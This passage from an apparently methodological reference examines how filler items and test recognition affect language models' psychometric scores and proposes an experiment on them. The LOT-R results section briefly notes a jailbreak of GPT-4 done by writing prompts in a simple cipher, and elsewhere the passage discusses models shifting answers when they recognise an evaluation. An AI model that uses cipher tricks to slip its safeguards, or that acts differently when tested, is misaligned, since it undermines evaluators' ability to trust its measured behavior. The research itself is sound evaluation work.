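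The same comparison could test whether a disguise works. If hiding the trait removes error, the disguised score should predict behavior better than the open score in the same models. Researchers would have to decide in advance which behavior each trait should predict, because with enough tasks some correlation will turn up by chance. They would also need many models. With 12 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.73 or higher. With 56, the threshold is about 0.37, and showing that one correlation is larger than another usually takes even more models.

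Telling a model to play a character can change its questionnaire scores without changing its behavior to match, so checking that the scores follow the persona isn't enough. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A persona with high self-regulation didn't reliably change risk-taking. Song and colleagues found a similar gap when they told seven models to answer as, for example, an older or a left-wing person. The shifts in the models' PVQ-40 answers resembled the differences in values between real groups (an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match), but the shifts in the probabilities they gave to replies to users did not (−0.03).

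This also limits what we can conclude from Okada and colleagues' forced-choice test. The test recovered the invented people's profiles fairly well, but those profiles were in the prompt. The correlations show that the models' answers reflected the descriptions, and a model could give such answers without behaving like the person described.

The behavior should come from a situation that the model doesn't recognise as a test. Ordinary user queries are a better choice than the card game, which is a published psychological task and, like the questionnaires, may have appeared in the model's training data. The improved agreement between Song and colleagues' rewritten questionnaires and the replies to users is therefore the most direct sign so far that a disguise can make a model's score more valid. This evidence is tentative because it comes from eight open models and a single set of replies that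 people wrote or selected in advance.

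## Testing filler items with a language model

The obvious experiment is to give a language model the same questionnaire with and without its fillers and compare the trait scores. Searches found no such study, though one may exist. Models have still answered many fillers, because researchers usually give them human questionnaires without removing any items. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls it common practice to keep the original items and only reformat them as prompts.

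### Fillers that models have already answered

In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the LOT-R to five models as part of PsychoBench, a set of 13 questionnaires. They kept the four fillers and described them as a way to hide the test's purpose. Each prompt contained all the statements in random order, and each model took the test ten times.

| Respondent | Average LOT-R score | Standard deviation |
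|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4, jailbroken | 19.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.9 | 2.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,288 people in the UK | 14.7 | 4.0 |

For the jailbroken version of GPT-4, the researchers wrote the prompts in a simple cipher, which makes the model more likely to ignore its safety restrictions. All these models are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

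In every run, text-davinci-003 got the maximum score of 24 with the fillers in view. The maximum is 24 for six items and would be 40 for ten, so the researchers evidently left the fillers out of the total. A model that agreed with everything would have scored 12, so text-davinci-003 must have agreed fully with the optimistic statements and disagreed fully with the pessimistic ones. The fillers can't have lowered its score, since no higher score is possible. They may have affected the other models, but none of them took the test without fillers.

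PsychoBench also includes the Bem Sex Role Inventory, in which 20 of the 60 items count toward a masculine score, 20 toward a feminine score and 20 toward neither. Huang and colleagues gave the models all 60.

A much newer study seems to have scored some fillers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The questionnaires included the BIS/BAS scales, though not the LOT-R. The BIS/BAS scales measure how strongly people respond to threats and rewards, and the standard version has 20 scored items and four fillers. The models saw each item in a separate request, so the fillers couldn't disguise what the test measured.

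Plisiecki and colleagues estimated a weight for each item from the models' answers and added up the weighted answers, instead of using the published scoring keys. They list 24 items for the BIS/BAS scales, so the four fillers apparently received weights too. They also list 32 items for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items and two attention checks.

This does little harm in a study that looks for patterns across all of a model's answers, but the resulting scores aren't the usual BIS/BAS scores. We also can't assume that the fillers received tiny weights, because a single component explained 47.1% of the differences between models across the 45 questionnaires. When models' answers on such different subjects rise and fall together, their answers to a filler may too.

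### A proposed experiment

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It uses five newly written items about optimism, three of them optimistic and two pessimistic.

| Condition | What the model sees in one prompt |
|---|---|
| Scored items only | The five optimism items |
| Unrelated fillers | The same five, mixed with five items on unrelated subjects |
| Other traits | The same five, mixed with five items on traits such as sociability and orderliness |
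| Fresh contexts | One optimism item, with a new session for each |

The five optimism items should stay in the same order whenever they appear together, because the effect of a different order could look like an effect of the fillers. No prompt should name the test. Researchers wouldn't need to write much software, since *QSTN* (2025), a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can already present items one at a time, in a batch or in a running conversation.

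Fillers for a model need more care than fillers for people. Plisiecki and colleagues found signs that models differ in how readily they endorse statements about feelings and bodily experiences. "I sleep well" is a harmless filler for a person, but it may prompt a model to answer as an AI with no such experiences, and it could then answer the next item the same way. The LOT-R's fillers about relaxing and enjoying friends have the same problem. An opinion such as "Maps are more useful than written directions" is safer.

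The researchers would take four measurements:

- **Construct recognition.** In a separate session, they show the model the same items and ask what these measure. They record whether it names optimism and whether it recognises a personality test at all. The second answer matters because GPT-4's answers changed when the prompt named a personality test. The session has to be separate because the question itself could make the model think about the purpose.
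- **Shift in the trait score.** This is the score in each condition minus the score in fresh contexts. The fresh-context score is only a reference point, since it isn't necessarily the true one.
- **Forward-reverse difference.** The researchers average the optimistic and pessimistic items separately and use the difference to estimate the trait, as Meyer and colleagues do. A plain average of five items would keep a fifth of any tendency to choose high numbers, because there is one more optimistic item than pessimistic. A tendency of 0.8 points would then add 0.16 points to the score.
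- **Agreement with behavior.** The same models answer ordinary requests for advice, such as one from a user who has applied for a job and wonders how it will go. Raters who haven't seen the questionnaire scores judge how hopeful each reply is.

The behavioral comparison is the only one of the four that tests validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly compares models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in real-world tasks.

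A lie scale would be a poor substitute for the second measurement. Huang and colleagues gave their models a 21-item lie scale, including "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" GPT-4 averaged 18.0, compared with about 7 for people, but a model that denies having bad habits may be telling the truth.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the predicted changes from the condition with scored items only.

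| Account | Recognition of optimism | Shift with unrelated fillers | Shift with items on other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers dilute the cues | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Single items give the construct away | Stays high | No change | No change |
| A longer test signals an evaluation | No clear prediction | Grows | Grows |
| More personality items signal an evaluation | No clear prediction | No change | Grows |

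If a model can recognise the construct from a single item, the fresh contexts should produce the same score as the other conditions. GPT-4's results contradict this prediction, because its scores changed greatly when Salecha and colleagues put more items in each prompt. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might recognise the construct from one item as easily as from ten.

The last two accounts both fit Salecha and colleagues' results, since every item they added was about personality. The condition with unrelated fillers distinguishes the two accounts. If the shift grows in that condition too, the length of the test is enough to cause it.

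A finding of no change would be ambiguous, because fillers both dilute the cues and lengthen the test. If dilution lowered the score by 0.3 points and length raised it by 0.3, the fillers would seem to do nothing. The researchers could check for this by adding a condition with the five scored items and five unscored optimism items. This prompt would be as long as the one with fillers but wouldn't dilute the cues. If the shift grows in this condition but not with the fillers, both effects are probably present.

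Fillers might also reduce recognition without reducing the shift, perhaps because the model picks whatever sounds good without identifying the construct. If they instead reduce the shift but not recognition, they must work in some way other than hiding the construct, such as by separating similar items so that the model is less inclined to make its answers match.

A smaller shift isn't always an improvement, because a model confused by the mixture of subjects might choose the middle option more often. In that case, the scores should agree less with how hopeful the models' advice is.

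### Published fillers and new ones

If a model's training data included the LOT-R, the published fillers may help the model recognise the test instead of hiding its purpose.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that one in 20 questionnaires with items about expecting good things is the LOT-R. From the optimism items alone, the odds that a questionnaire is the LOT-R are 1 to 19. Now suppose that the item about keeping busy appears in every copy of the LOT-R but in only one in 50 of the other questionnaires. Seeing it multiplies the odds by 50:

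1/19 × 50 = 50/19, a probability of about 72%

A second, independent filler that is equally rare elsewhere would raise the probability to over 99%. The filler about keeping busy identifies the optimism test better than the optimism items do, even though it has nothing to do with optimism.

Researchers could test whether the published fillers help a model recognize the LOT-R by replacing them with new ones. They would give the model the six scored items with either the original fillers or four new ones on similar subjects, such as unwinding after work and having a full calendar. In a separate session, they would ask which questionnaire the items come from. If the published fillers help the model recognize the test, it should name the LOT-R more often when it sees them, and its optimism score may also rise.

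One new set of fillers isn't enough, because rewording can change a model's answers for reasons other than familiarity. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked models about the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley, and then about an equivalent dilemma with an airplane. GPT-4o chose to act in 100% of its answers about the trolley and 75.2% of those about the airplane. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 100% and 45.6%. Researchers should write perhaps ten new sets. If the original set produces a higher score than any of the ten, familiarity is a plausible reason.

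Some evidence suggests that models rarely remember the exact wording of questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on 68 items from workplace questionnaires, and no model could reproduce more than 4.7% of the items. But these were Lithuanian translations, which are probably much rarer in training data than the English LOT-R. A model might also recognise a set of items even if it couldn't reproduce their wording.

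### Why repeated runs are not separate respondents

Researchers can run a model a thousand times in an afternoon, but they have still tested only one model, so the results are not equivalent to answers from a thousand people. Huang and colleagues treated runs like people when they used t-tests to compare ten runs of each model with human samples. GPT-4's average on the LOT-R was 1.5 points above that of the people in the UK, a difference that isn't significant at their 1% threshold. With 100 runs and the same average and spread, the t-value would be about 6, far beyond the threshold.

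The standard deviations in the LOT-R table also measure different kinds of variation. The 4.0 for people is how much individuals differ in optimism, while GPT-4's 2.2 is how much one model's score changes when the researchers shuffle the items and ask again.

More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but they don't show whether the result depends on some detail of that prompt. Schelb and colleagues collected 5,250 completed copies of a depression questionnaire from each of several models, sending every question as a separate prompt. When they reversed the order of the answer options and renumbered them, the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell enough to move them into a different severity category.

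Some researchers create variety by changing the prompt. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) combines different biographical descriptions and instructions to produce many simulated respondents. But when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, each simulated employee's answers were less spread out than a real person's (an average standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19). The simulated answers were also too consistent with one another, which would inflate Cronbach's alpha. Personas have another drawback in a study of fillers, because the scores describe the characters instead of the model.

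A better approach is to treat each model as one respondent, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* does, and use the runs only to measure that respondent more precisely. The uncertainty in the average effect of fillers is then:

standard error = √(variance between models ÷ number of models + variance between runs ÷ total number of runs)

Suppose the effect of fillers varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, as the shift did among the eight models in Salecha and colleagues' experiment, and that single runs vary by 0.4 points. With 1,000 runs of one model, the standard error is still 0.21, because extra runs reduce the error from variation between runs but not the error from differences between models. With ten runs of each of 20 models, 200 in total, it falls to about 0.055. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of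 about 0.15 points.

Even 20 models aren't fully independent, since models from the same company share training data and methods. But models from the same company can still score very differently. On the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across their questionnaires, the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.
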